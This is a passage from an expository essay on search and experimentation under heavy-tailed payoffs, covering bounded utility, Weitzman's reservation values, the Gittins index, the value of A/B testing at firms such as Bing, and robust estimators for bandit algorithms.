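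Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adds that someone who values total well-being but bounds its utility will sometimes choose an option that is worse for some people in expectation and better for nobody. But Kosonen also points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require bounded utility, so the bound is hardly ad hoc.

These objections are much weaker for a private searcher. Nobody can spend unlimited money on their own life, and Beckstead and Thomas allow that even extra years of happy life may have bounded value for the person who lives them. House sellers can therefore reasonably cap the value they assign to payoffs. A charity looking for a way to save lives would find it harder to justify valuing the last million lives less than the first million.

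Ignoring small probabilities leads to a problem that Kosonen calls the Independence Money Pump, which bounded utility avoids. Suppose someone ignores chances below one in a million and prefers a 1% chance of a billion to a certain 10. Now make both prizes conditional on an event with a chance of one in 100,000. The chance of the billion falls to one in ten million and is ignored, but the chance of the 10 is still large enough to count, so the preference reverses. This person would pay a tiny amount to swap the first gamble for the second and, if the event occurs, would pay again to swap back, although they could have kept the original gamble for free. Kosonen examines several ways out, including resolute choice, but still regards the money pump as a difficult challenge.

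Unbounded preferences are also vulnerable to a money pump. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes Lin, who values money linearly and holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. Someone will soon tell her what her ticket pays, then offer her a fresh ticket in exchange for hers plus $100. Whatever her ticket pays, she will want the fresh one, because its expected value is infinite. Before she learns the payout, however, she considers the two tickets equally good, so she sees the exchange as a loss of $100. She therefore pays $50 to avoid the meeting, even though she could have attended and kept her ticket. A searcher at α = 1 is in Lin's position after every draw, because any find looks worse than the next draw once the searcher knows the find's value.

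Arntzenius and colleagues' defence of Eve would also apply to Lin, who loses money only because she can't bind her future self. Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence would excuse the same behaviour in ordinary gambles with finitely many outcomes, where most decision theorists treat it as a sign of irrational preferences. Anyone who accepts the standard theory for finite gambles because it prevents such losses therefore has the same reason to reject Lin's preferences.

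They require only that there be no endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before. This is weaker than requiring utility to be bounded in the usual sense. A searcher could regard finding a cure for their child's disease as infinitely better than any sum of money and still satisfy the condition, provided that the value of money levels off. But a searcher who values Pareto-distributed finds in proportion to their size cannot satisfy it, because the possible finds include an endless series in which each is at least twice as large as the one before.

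Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, gives a different defence of expected value, based on considering many decisions together. Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want the option with the highest expected value chosen every time over a long series of decisions, and that this preference should guide each decision in the series. The argument is persuasive when good and bad luck have time to average out. Kosonen gives a case in which they don't. Every fifty years, Satan offers to flip a coin heavily biased towards tails. Heads brings an immense reward, and tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone. The reward is large enough that accepting has the higher expected value each time, but the chance of even one head in 20 million flips is negligible, so always maximizing expected value will almost certainly turn out worse than always refusing.

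Intuition may not be reliable about such extreme cases. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people reject long shots partly because, in real life, someone who offers a tiny chance of an enormous reward is probably mistaken or lying. A searcher can account for that suspicion by assigning lower probabilities to very large finds. If the resulting distribution has a finite mean, the ordinary threshold rule applies again.

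## Several places to search: Weitzman's rule and the Gittins index

So far the searcher has had only one source to draw from. A company with several research projects also has to choose which to try next. The reservation value solves this problem too, as long as every source has a finite mean.

### Pandora's boxes

Weitzman posed and solved the problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), thirty years before the dismal theorem. Pandora faces several closed boxes. Box i contains a prize Xᵢ and costs cᵢ to open. She knows the distribution of each prize, and the prizes are independent. She can open the boxes in any order, stop whenever she likes and keep the best prize she has found.

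Weitzman's example is a company that can develop two technologies for making the same product and will use at most one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period to develop and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. The company should still start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, less risky and better on average. Starting with omega makes the programme worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company never has to pay for alpha, whereas if it starts with alpha and saves only 55, it will still want to try omega.

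The solution gives each box its own reservation value Vᵢ. Without delays, this comes from the same equation as before:

E(Xᵢ − Vᵢ)+ = cᵢ

Pandora opens the closed box with the highest reservation value and stops once her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. With the equation adjusted for delays, omega's reservation value is 58.0 and alpha's is 55.8.

A box that contains R with probability p and otherwise nothing has reservation value R − c/p, if this is positive. So if two such boxes have the same expected net gain, pR − c, the one less likely to succeed comes first. More generally, Vᵢ doesn't change when probability is moved around below it, but it rises when the prizes above it are spread out. Weitzman concludes that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation".

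Looking one step ahead shows correctly when to stop, but opening the box with the highest expected gain from a single opening can give the wrong order. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example. A searcher holds 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, and the second contains 18 with probability 1/5. The first box has the higher expected gain net of cost (1, against 0.6), but the second has the higher reservation value (13, against 12). Starting with the second box is worth 11.4 on average, and starting with the first is worth 11.3.

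### Why descending order is optimal

Weitzman's proof uses induction on the number of boxes. A shorter proof, from 2016, appears in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018). A story about an investor conveys the idea behind this shorter proof.

Suppose an investor pays the fee whenever Pandora opens a box. In return, if she takes that box's prize, the investor receives any part of it above the box's reservation value Vᵢ. The fee equals E(Xᵢ − Vᵢ)+, so on average the investor breaks even if Pandora always takes a prize that exceeds its box's reservation value, and loses money if she sometimes leaves such a prize behind. Pandora therefore does at least as well under this contract as she would by paying the fees herself.

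Under the contract, she keeps min(Xᵢ, Vᵢ) from the box she takes. Whatever she does, her expected net payoff is therefore at most

E[the largest of min(Xᵢ, Vᵢ) over all boxes].

Weitzman's rule reaches this bound. Suppose Pandora opens a box and finds a prize above its reservation value. None of the boxes still closed has a higher reservation value, so she stops. Her earlier prizes were all smaller, or she would have stopped before opening this box, so she takes the new prize and the investor breaks even. A similar check shows that she always takes the prize from the box with the largest min(Xᵢ, Vᵢ).

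A box with an infinite mean has no finite reservation value, so the proof needs every mean to be finite. Weitzman tacitly assumes this when he takes the expected gain over the payoff already in hand to fall to zero as that payoff grows. Doval's *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (2017) states the condition explicitly.

If there are finitely many boxes and every prize has a finite mean, every policy has a well-defined expected net payoff, even when the prizes have infinite variance. This is because the total cost is at most the sum of the fees, and the best prize also has a finite mean.

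### The Gittins index

Opening a box reveals everything about it at once, but some projects reveal their quality gradually and pay rewards along the way. *The Gittins Index Is Optimal for Dynamic Allocation with Conditionally Independent Filtrations* (Wang, 2023) describes a model in which an investigator works on one project in each period while the others stay unchanged. Each period of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor β below 1. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, whose name compares the projects to slot machines.

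John Gittins solved it in the 1970s by giving each project an index that depends on that project alone. The investigator should always work on the project with the highest index.

One way to define a project's Gittins index is to suppose that the investigator has only that project and can retire at any time for a payment M. The investigator should continue if M is small and retire at once if M is large. The index is the value of M at which continuing and retiring are equally good.

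Gittins's original definition uses a ratio. Let τ be any rule for when to stop working on the project, after at least one period. Then

(1 − β)M = the highest possible value of (expected discounted reward until τ) / (expected discounted time until τ).

The two definitions agree because a payment of M is worth the same as an income of (1 − β)M every period forever. Working until τ and then retiring delays that income. The delay is worthwhile exactly when the project's expected discounted reward is at least (1 − β)M times the expected discounted time spent on it.

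For example, suppose β = 0.9 and a new project pays nothing in its first period. With probability 1/5 it pays 10 in every later period, and otherwise it never pays anything. The best plan is to abandon the project if it fails. The expected discounted reward is 0.2 × 90 = 18 and the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, so the ratio is about 6.4. An investigator who also has a safe project that pays 6 per period should therefore try the new one first, even though it fails four times out of five.

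For a closed box without discounting, the Gittins index equals the reservation value because the same retirement comparison defines both. The index of an open box is its prize. Scully and Terenin can therefore reduce both parts of Weitzman's rule to always taking the action with the highest index. *Schedules and Prioritization* (2026) derives index rules from assumptions about how people rank schedules of work, and recovers Weitzman's equation in the limit without discounting. Its boxes can contain only finitely many different prizes, so the mean prize cannot be infinite.

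The Gittins index also needs an integrability condition, meaning that certain expectations must be finite. Wang requires a project's discounted rewards to have a finite expected sum. Scully and Terenin allow either discounted rewards with a fixed upper limit, or a project that is certain to end and whose rewards have absolute values with a finite expected sum.

Suppose that the new project instead pays a Pareto-distributed amount X in every period after the first, with X fixed once the investigator has seen it. The index per period, g, then solves g = 9 E(X − g)+. The index is 1.7 for α = 3 and 6.9 for α = 1.5. For α of 1 or less, the equation has no solution, even with discounting.

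### A sure prize and two Pareto boxes

Suppose that each of three boxes costs 0.02 to open. One contains a sure prize of 100, and the other two contain Pareto draws.

| Box | Average prize | Median prize | Chance of more than 100 | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure prize | 100 | 100 | None | 99.98 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.5 | 1.26 | 1 in a million | 5 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 3 | 1.59 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |

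The searcher should open the box with α = 1.5 first. In 999 cases out of 1,000 it contains less than 100, so the searcher then opens the box with the sure prize and ends up with 99.96. In the remaining case the prize averages 300. The search is worth 100.16 on average, compared with 99.98 for opening only the box with the sure prize. The searcher never opens the box with α = 3.

Rescaling the two Pareto boxes so that all three have an average prize of 100 changes the indices to about 370 million for α = 1.5, 2,700 for α = 3 and 99.98 for the sure prize. When the fee is low, the index depends far more on the tail of the prize distribution than on its average.

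In the original example, the order of opening matters very little, and nearly all the benefit comes from opening the α = 1.5 box at all. Opening it second would reduce the searcher's average payoff by only 0.00002, because opening it first saves the other fee of 0.02 just once in a thousand searches.

The α = 1.5 box would still come first if every prize above 125 counted as 125, so its rank does not depend on extremely large prizes. It depends more on the fee and on how the searcher values money. If the fee is above about 0.2 per box, the sure prize comes first and the search ends there. With logarithmic utility and a fee of 0.02 in log units, the sure prize has an index of 98 and the α = 1.5 box has an index of only 10.

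The ranking also assumes that the searcher can open as many boxes as they like. Someone who can open only one should take the sure prize. Weitzman likewise notes that alpha is the better choice if the company can develop only one technology. The rule can also fail when prizes are correlated, because opening one box then reveals something about the others.

Doval studies a searcher who may take a box without opening it, such as a student who accepts a place at a school without visiting. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. A visit to either costs 0.25. The reservation values are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, but the student should visit B first. If B is worth 0, the student can accept A unseen and save the cost of a visit. This plan is worth 2.63 on average, compared with 2.56 for visiting A first. With a third school,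 the best order can depend on what the student finds at the first school visited, so no fixed index gives the right order.

Scully and Terenin argue that the index is still a useful design principle in problems where it is not exactly optimal. The principle is to compare each uncertain option with a sure amount that would be equally good. They report that policies built this way often perform very well, but they say it is an open problem to guarantee how close these policies come to optimal.

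### When searching costs time instead of money

A heavy tail dominates the ranking in these examples because the fee is tiny and fixed. The result is different for the searcher Makowski and colleagues study, who spends only time and starts a new search after every accepted find. With several sources, the threshold r from E(X − r)+ = r serves as an index, and the searcher should always draw from the source with the highest r. Switching between sources brings no gain over this. Each source's payoff must have a positive part with a finite mean and some chance of being nonnegative.

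Makowski and colleagues also consider finds that take varying amounts of time to carry out. If a find takes μ units of time on average instead of one, the threshold r solves r = μ E(X − r)+. The table compares four sources whose payoffs all average 1.

| Source | r when a find takes 1 unit | r when a find takes 1,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.62 | 3.3 |
| Exponential | 0.57 | 5.2 |
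| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.50 | 5.3 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.53 | 53 |

When finds take 1 unit, the normal source comes first and both Pareto sources come last, because the thresholds are so low that ordinary draws often reach them and the far tail adds little to the average rate of return. When finds take 1,000 units, looking at one more offer takes little time by comparison, and the source with α = 1.5 is ahead by a factor of ten. A heavy tail is therefore a reason to search a source first only if looking takes little time relative to what the searcher stands to gain.

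### Planning how far to search

Some searches have a fixed order and need preparation. An oil company cannot build a production site before it has drilled an exploratory well, and it may have to pay in advance to keep later stages open. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) models a searcher who first pays for access to a certain number of stages and can buy more later.

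The reservation value at each stage then depends on what the searcher has already paid for. In one example, every stage yields 100 with probability 1/2 and costs 10 to explore. After two stages, a company that has already bought access to the third continues if it holds less than 80. If it must still pay another 10 for access, it continues only if it holds less than 60.

Sonal and colleagues show that heavy tails widen this gap. Suppose the average payoff is 1, exploring a stage costs 0.02, and access to the third stage costs another 0.02. The two reservation values are 3.9 and 3.2 for exponential payoffs, 370 and 93 for Pareto payoffs with α = 1.5, and about 3 × 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹² for Pareto payoffs with α = 1.1. If the mean stays fixed, the gap grows without limit as α falls towards 1.

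They conclude that heavy tails favour broader plans, but the gap exaggerates how much a broader plan is worth. A company without access can always buy it for 0.02, so already having it is worth at most 0.02 at that point, whatever the tail. The two companies also rarely act differently, because a single draw with α = 1.5 lands between 93 and 370 only about once in 5,000 times. A better argument for planning broadly is that a company facing heavy-tailed payoffs will almost always want to continue, so it should buy access early if access costs more later.

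### Two boxes with infinite means

Two boxes have prizes with the same tail index, α. Box A costs 0.02 to open and contains an ordinary Pareto draw. Box B costs 0.01 and contains ten times such a draw. Box B is plainly better, and its index is higher for every α above 1.

| α | Index of box A | Index of box B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 40 million |
| 1.1 | about 10²⁷ | about 10⁴¹ |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

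At α = 1 the indices are equal, so the rule no longer favors B. They would still be equal if the fee for A were a million or if A were empty 99.9% of the time.

Scully and Terenin's definition allows an infinite index, but under their conditions it arises only when a step costs nothing and cannot immediately end the process. Taking such a step first is harmless, whereas opening a box whose prize has an infinite mean costs money and usually yields little. Their design principle does not help with such a box, because no sure amount is as good as an infinite expected prize.

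The optimality proof also becomes uninformative, because its upper bound on the expected net payoff is now infinite. Every policy that opens an infinite-mean box and takes whatever is inside reaches that bound, so opening only A is as optimal as opening only B.

If the searcher follows the rule literally, the order of A and B doesn't affect the final prize or the total cost, because the searcher opens both. Every infinite-mean box comes before every finite-mean box, and no prize is large enough to stop the search while an infinite-mean box remains closed. A searcher who finds a billion in B still pays to open A. The order matters when the searcher can afford only one box, or when A and B are sources that can supply any number of draws. In both cases the rule permits the searcher to use A and never try B.

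Stochastic dominance favours B, but it cannot rank every pair. For example, it cannot rank a box containing a Pareto draw with α = 0.9 against one containing a thousand times a Pareto draw with α = 1, at the same fee. The second is more likely to exceed any given level from 1 up to 10³⁰, and the first is more likely to exceed any level beyond that. Capping payoffs makes both indices finite again, and the second box has the higher index unless the cap is above about 10³⁰.

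## The value of information when rare successes dominate

Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals exactly what is inside. But most tests of a new idea measure its effect with some error, and reducing the error takes a larger test. A company with many ideas therefore has to decide how much to test each one before adopting or dropping it.

### Perfect and sample information

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose a company can adopt or reject an idea. Rejecting it pays nothing. Adopting it has a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of losing 20, for an average loss of 8, so a company that knows nothing more should reject it. If the company could learn the outcome first, it would adopt the idea only in the good case and gain 10 on average, which is the value of perfect information.

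Real tests provide sample information, which can mislead. Suppose a test gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the idea is good or bad. The verdict is favourable in 26% of cases, and the idea is then worth 16.9 on average, so the test is worth 0.26 × 16.9 = 4.4. A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the idea loses 2.9 on average even after a favourable verdict, and the company therefore rejects it whatever the result. In this example, a test has value only if its accuracy exceeds 64%.

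The expected gain from one more draw, E(X − m)+, used earlier in the search problem, is the value of perfect information about X. It is how much a searcher who would otherwise keep a find worth m gains on average by learning X before choosing between the two.

With two options, the value of perfect information is the smaller of the expected gain from adopting, with losses counted as zero, and the expected loss, with gains counted as zero. In the example these are 10 and 18, so the value is 10. An infinite variance alone therefore doesn't make the value infinite or undefined. If only the expected gain is infinite, adopting the idea untested already has an infinite expectation, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no answer. Colyvan's method, which averages the difference outcome by outcome, still gives a finite value, equal to the expected loss that the information avoids. If the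 expected gain and expected loss are both infinite, as for a Cauchy distribution, perfect information improves on each option by an infinite expected amount.

### Thin tails and the minimum useful test

In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero for somebody who has none. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) explains why. A very small test is unlikely to move anyone far from their prior beliefs, so it almost never changes the decision. As a result, the value of a test at first grows faster than its size, and tests have a minimum efficient scale.

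Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, work out the case in which both the prior and the measurement error are normal. Let the idea's quality have mean M and standard deviation s, and let a test on n units have a standard error of σ/√n. Write m for M/s, and θ for s²/(s² + σ²/n), the share of the variation in test results that comes from real differences between ideas. The test is worth

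f(n) = s × [√θ φ(m/√θ) − |m| Φ(−|m|/√θ)],

where φ is the normal density and Φ the normal probability of falling below a given value.

Their example is a company with 1,000 similar business units. It expects a typical innovation to reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and σ is 30. Perfect information about one innovation is worth 0.42% of revenue. The table applies the formula to tests of different sizes, and then to a company that has plenty of such ideas and divides its 1,000 units equally among them.

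| Units in each test | Value of one test (% of revenue) | Ideas tested | Total value (% of revenue) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Almost 0 | 1,000 | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 50 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 25 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 |

Increasing a test from 10 units to 20 more than quadruples its value. Beyond 18 units, each additional unit adds less than the one before, and the best test size is around 40 units. When tails are thin, splitting the units too finely destroys nearly all the value, but this doesn't justify putting every unit into one test.

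Experimenters usually choose a sample size with a power calculation. They pick the smallest effect worth detecting and make the test large enough to detect it 80% of the time. If that effect is 2.5%, the test here needs about 890 units. If testing all 1,000 units costs 1% of revenue, testing 890 loses about 0.5% of revenue on average, whereas the best test uses 110 units and gains 0.16%. The power calculation could equally have given too small a sample, since it doesn't account for the prior or the cost.

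### Heavy tails and the value of a small test

Large effects are easier to detect than small ones. Suppose one in ten ideas from source A gains 1, one in a thousand from source B gains 100, and all the others lose 0.2. Perfect information is worth 0.1 per idea for both sources. But a test with a standard error of 10 almost always distinguishes B's successes from its other ideas, because their effects are ten standard errors higher. Separating A's successes as clearly would require about 7,000 times as many users.

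Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, turn this into a general result about how to divide scarce test subjects among ideas. A company has a number of ideas and a limited pool of users. Each test measures an idea's quality with normal error, and the company adopts every idea whose average quality, given its result, is positive. Its payoff is the sum of the qualities it adopts. In the 2018 draft, Azevedo and colleagues assume that quality has a negative mean and Pareto-like tails with index α above 1. They prove that, as n approaches zero, the marginal value of a test of size n behaves like

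n^((α − 3)/2),

apart from factors that change much more slowly. When α is below 3, the first bit of data has an infinite marginal value. When α is above 3, it has none, as in Radner and Stiglitz's theorem. That theorem effectively assumes that quality lies within a bounded range, which rules out heavy tails from the start.

Their heuristic derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose the company adopts an idea only if its result is at least 5 standard errors above zero. It will then catch practically every idea whose true quality is more than 7 standard errors above zero, and 7 standard errors is 7σ/√n. The density of quality falls like δ^(−α−1), so the value of catching these ideas is proportional to

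∫ δ × δ^(−α−1) dδ = ∫ δ^(−α) dδ, from 7σ/√n upward.

This integral is proportional to (σ/√n)^(−(α−1)), and therefore to n^((α−1)/2). Its derivative with respect to n is proportional to n^((α−3)/2). The exponent does not depend on the numbers 5 and 7, though the full proof shows that the best cutoff, measured in standard errors, rises slowly as tests get smaller.

The boundary at 3 comes from the square root in the standard error, whereas many earlier results depended on a finite mean or variance. Cutting a test to a quarter of its size doubles its standard error and so doubles the quality an idea needs to stand out. The value above the new level is smaller by a factor of 2^(α−1). At α = 3 this factor is 4, so four quarter-size tests are worth exactly as much as one full-size test.

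| α | Value of a quarter-size test, relative to a full-size one | Four quarter-size tests, relative to one full-size test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.15 | 90% | 3.6 times |
| 2 | 50% | 2 times |
| 3 | 25% | Equal |
| 5 | 6% | A quarter |

These ratios hold for tests that are already small. If α is below 3, the company should test every idea, and if it has few enough users, it should divide them equally among the ideas. If α is above 3 and users are few, it should test only some of the ideas, with more users on each. For very large tests the tail hardly matters, because the marginal value of more data falls like 1/n² under any prior. The extra data only settle cases in which the effect is close to zero and the wrong choice does little harm.

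The argument holds only if measurement error is thin-tailed. Otherwise, an extreme result may just be an extreme error, and Tripuraneni and Perrault (2021) argue for aggressively downweighting or truncating such data.

### The evidence from Bing

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, screens changes with A/B tests, which show a new version to some randomly chosen users and the old version to others. In the 2018 draft, Azevedo and colleagues analyse 1,466 of an initial 1,505 tests, after removing some with engineering or design problems. The average test had 19 million users and ran for 11 days. The main measure was the success rate, the share of queries on which users found what they were looking for, as judged from their behaviour. Most effects were tiny. The measured changes had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest was 1.5%. People at the company valued a 1% improvement at hundreds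 of millions of dollars.

Fitting a Student t distribution to the true effects gave a tail index of 1.15 for the success rate, so the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. According to Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*, a later version of the paper attributes 74.8% of the historical gains to the top 2% of ideas. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* describes one such success, a change in how Bing displayed advertisements. It took an engineer a few days to build, and Bing left it untested for months because nobody could tell how valuable it was. The change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

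Testing 20% more ideas on the same number of users would have raised the total gain by 18.49% according to the 2018 draft, and by 17.05% according to the later version. The power law alone gives nearly the same figures. Spreading the users over 1.2 times as many ideas multiplies the total gain by 1.2^((3−α)/2), an increase of 18.4% at α = 1.15 and 16.7% at α = 1.31. The gain rises almost in proportion to the number of ideas because smaller tests lose little of their value. By the draft's estimate, a test on 1 million users has 75% of the value of one on 20 million.

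The calculation assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones. The draft gives some anecdotal and preliminary evidence for this. In parts of Bing, about 20% of finished ideas failed a check before they reached users, and that check seemed to predict real results poorly. The later version also estimates that the extra tests would pay for themselves even if each had a fixed cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

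The tail estimate is harder to trust than the arithmetic. A faulty test can produce a large false effect, for example by slowing down one version of a page or recording clicks more reliably on one version than the other. A few such errors would make normally distributed effects look heavy-tailed. Azevedo and colleagues discarded every test that showed signs of a fault, which should help, but an estimate of the tail always depends heavily on a few extreme results. Pooling ideas that engineers already knew were promising with ones they knew were poor would also distort the estimate.

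The same experiments also support opposite policies, depending on which measure the company cares about. Three other short-run measures had tail indices between 0.84 and 1.32. An index of 0.84 implies an infinite mean, so the theorem does not apply to that measure. Two measures of long-run engagement had indices of about 4, which would favour a few large tests. Engineers considered the long-run measures more important but rarely relied on them, because those measures hardly ever moved.

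Azevedo and colleagues also assume that the gains from separate improvements add up, although two improvements to the same page may overlap. They warn against applying the numbers from Bing, a mature product, to newer products or to fields such as anti-poverty programmes. However, their 2019 survey of the field cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay too.

### Later work on testing programmes

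The case for more and smaller tests does not depend on heavy tails. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, fitted normal distributions to the effects of past tests at Netflix. With a pool of 250 million users, no costs and enough ideas of typical quality, the best programme would run several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix did. The table of business units shows the same pattern. Even with thin tails there is a best size for a test, and Netflix's tests, at several million users each, were far larger. A fixed cost per test reduced the best number of tests, but it remained well above current practice.

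Sudijono and colleagues also criticize adopting only ideas whose results are statistically significant at the 5% level. In their simulations, following this rule can mean losing nearly 80% of the available gains. The rule becomes the right one if adopting an idea costs about as much as a year's work by several engineers, a cost they consider realistic for only some ideas.

In *Rewarding Noise*, Kessler (2026) studies teams that choose their own tests and earn credit for the measured effects of what they launch. These teams gain from running many imprecise tests, because some will look excellent by luck. In 2024 the owners of one part of Amazon's site began scoring results by their posterior mean, which discounts a measured effect more heavily when the test is noisy. The number of tests fell by about 15%, the typical standard error fell by more than 30%, and the true effects became more spread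 out, which suggests that teams tried bolder ideas. Kessler estimates that testing became about 60% more valuable, even though launches fell by more than half. Another part of the site, which kept the old scoring, showed no such change.

The criteria for launching changed at the same time, so the new scoring may not account for the whole result. The result is consistent with the findings from Bing, which concern a company that already discounts lucky results correctly. But it shows how the advice to run many small tests can fail when a company follows it without changing how it rewards people. Kessler's model implies that the problem gets worse as testing becomes cheaper, because teams drift towards running as many of the least ambitious tests as they can.

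Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* that paying teams by long-run value instead of by launches can also fail. A company can't make its engineers pay the full cost of a harmful launch, so they may still profit from testing bad ideas. In some versions of the model, the best contract includes a bonus for each launch, and when the typical idea has no effect, the best contract consists only of that bonus.

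### When to drop an idea

Azevedo and colleagues' theorem applies to tests whose size is fixed in advance, but it suggests a stopping rule for a company that can look at early results. Suppose Bing has tested an idea on 1 million users and is deciding where to send the next 19 million. Extending every test to 20 million users adds only a third to the gain from the first million. Using the same 19 million users to test 19 new ideas, a million each, adds 57 times as much.

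The exception is an idea with an extreme first result. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives a Student t prior close to the Bing estimates, with a tail index of 1.31, and a normal prior that roughly matches the mean and variance of the same data. The next table uses both priors to interpret a test on 1 million users, which has a standard error of about 0.1%.

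| Measured improvement | Expected true improvement, heavy-tailed prior | Expected true improvement, normal prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 0.004% | 0.005% |
| 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.008% |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.012% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.015% |

A result of 0.2% is two standard errors above zero, which most companies would call significant. Under the heavy-tailed prior, it is almost certainly luck, and the company should drop the idea. A result of 0.5% is two and a half times as large, but it implies a true improvement about a hundred times as large. Under the normal prior, the expected improvement rises gradually but stays tiny, so the company learns little from any plausible first result, and stopping early wastes the test because it was too small to be useful.

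The cost of adopting an idea raises the cutoff for adoption. For a full test on 20 million users, Azevedo and colleagues calculate that an idea must score at least 0.47 standard errors above zero if adoption is free, and 2.39 if it costs the equivalent of a 0.01% improvement. Raising that cost fivefold moves the cutoff only to 3.61, because scores that high mostly reflect real effects.

Broken tests also tend to produce extreme results, so an extreme result needs a second test before anyone trusts it. Bing repeated the advertising experiment several times before accepting the 12% result.

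Dropping ideas quickly is compatible with the very long searches recommended earlier for heavy tails, because a heavy tail is a reason to keep drawing new ideas and to devote few resources to each. The advice weakens when good new ideas are scarce or expensive, since there is then no better idea to test on the users freed by dropping one. It also depends on great ideas looking great early. A drug that shows its benefit only after years of treatment would produce an ordinary first result, and a company following this rule would drop it.

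## Bandit algorithms when rewards are heavy-tailed

A bandit algorithm decides what to try next after each result, whereas an A/B test of fixed size divides its users before any results arrive. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a learner has K sources of reward, called arms, and draws from one of them in each of n rounds. The learner has no prior over the reward distributions, so it can't compute a Gittins index. It keeps every reward, while a searcher keeps only one find.

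The usual measure of performance is regret. If μ* is the mean of the best arm, then

regret = n × μ* − the expected total reward over n rounds.

Each draw from an arm whose mean is Δ below the best arm's mean, μ*, adds Δ to the regret. If an algorithm doesn't learn from past rewards, its regret grows in proportion to the number of draws, n. With thin-tailed rewards, good algorithms keep regret to a multiple of log n.

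### Why the sample mean misleads

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 on every draw. Arm B gives 1,000 with probability 1/500 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 2. Arm C gives 1,000 with probability 1/10,000 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 0.1. After 100 draws, B has produced only zeros in 82% of cases and C in 99%. A learner who sees 100 zeros from an arm can hardly tell whether it is B, the best arm, or C, the worst. If C produces a reward early, its average stays above A's until the thousandth draw.

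The standard remedy is an upper-confidence rule. For each arm, the learner estimates the mean, adds a margin of error that shrinks as the arm gets more draws, and then draws from the arm with the highest total. The margin has to be very reliable because the learner depends on it in every round. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) allows an error probability of 1/t² in round t, which is one in a million by round 1,000.

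At that level of confidence, the sample mean needs a very wide margin of error. Consider an arm that pays about 31,600 with probability one in a billion and otherwise nothing. Its variance is 1 and its mean is almost zero. It has a one-in-a-million chance of paying out in 1,000 draws, and if it does, the sample mean is about 32. A learner who knows only that the variance is at most 1 must therefore allow for an error of about 32. With a better estimator, a margin of 0.24 is enough for the same number of draws.

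### Robust estimates of the mean

Bubeck and colleagues assume that the expectation of |X|^(1 + ε) is at most u for every arm, where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, the variance is finite. A Pareto source meets the condition for some u whenever α is above 1 + ε. They consider three estimators, each with a permitted error probability δ.

- The truncated mean counts a reward as zero if it is too large. The cutoff for the t-th draw is (ut/log(1/δ)) to the power 1/(1 + ε). Leaving out large rewards biases the estimate, but the bias shrinks as the cutoff rises.
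- The median-of-means splits the draws into about 8 log(1/δ) blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. A single jackpot distorts only one block, so it barely moves the median.
- Catoni's estimator starts from the fact that deviations from the sample mean add up to zero. It compresses large deviations, so that they count only in proportion to their logarithm, and finds the value around which the compressed deviations add up to zero.

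Catoni's estimator gives the smallest margins, but only for ε = 1. The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) notes that it also depends on the variance, which the learner has to know or bound.

All three estimators enter the upper-confidence rule in much the same way. In round t, an arm with s draws so far gets the index

estimate + u^(1/(1+ε)) × (C log t / s)^(ε/(1+ε)),

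where C is a constant that depends on the estimator. For the median-of-means and Catoni's estimator, the bound u applies to distances from the mean instead of to the rewards themselves. Catoni's version also draws from every arm at least 8 log t times before relying on its estimate.

The exponent on s determines how fast the margin shrinks with more draws. Halving the margin takes four times as many draws at ε = 1, eight times as many at ε = 0.5, and 2,048 times as many at ε = 0.1.

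### What a heavier tail costs

With u = 1 and the truncated mean, Bubeck and colleagues prove that regret is at most the sum, over all the worse arms, of

8 (4/Δ)^(1/ε) log n + 5Δ.

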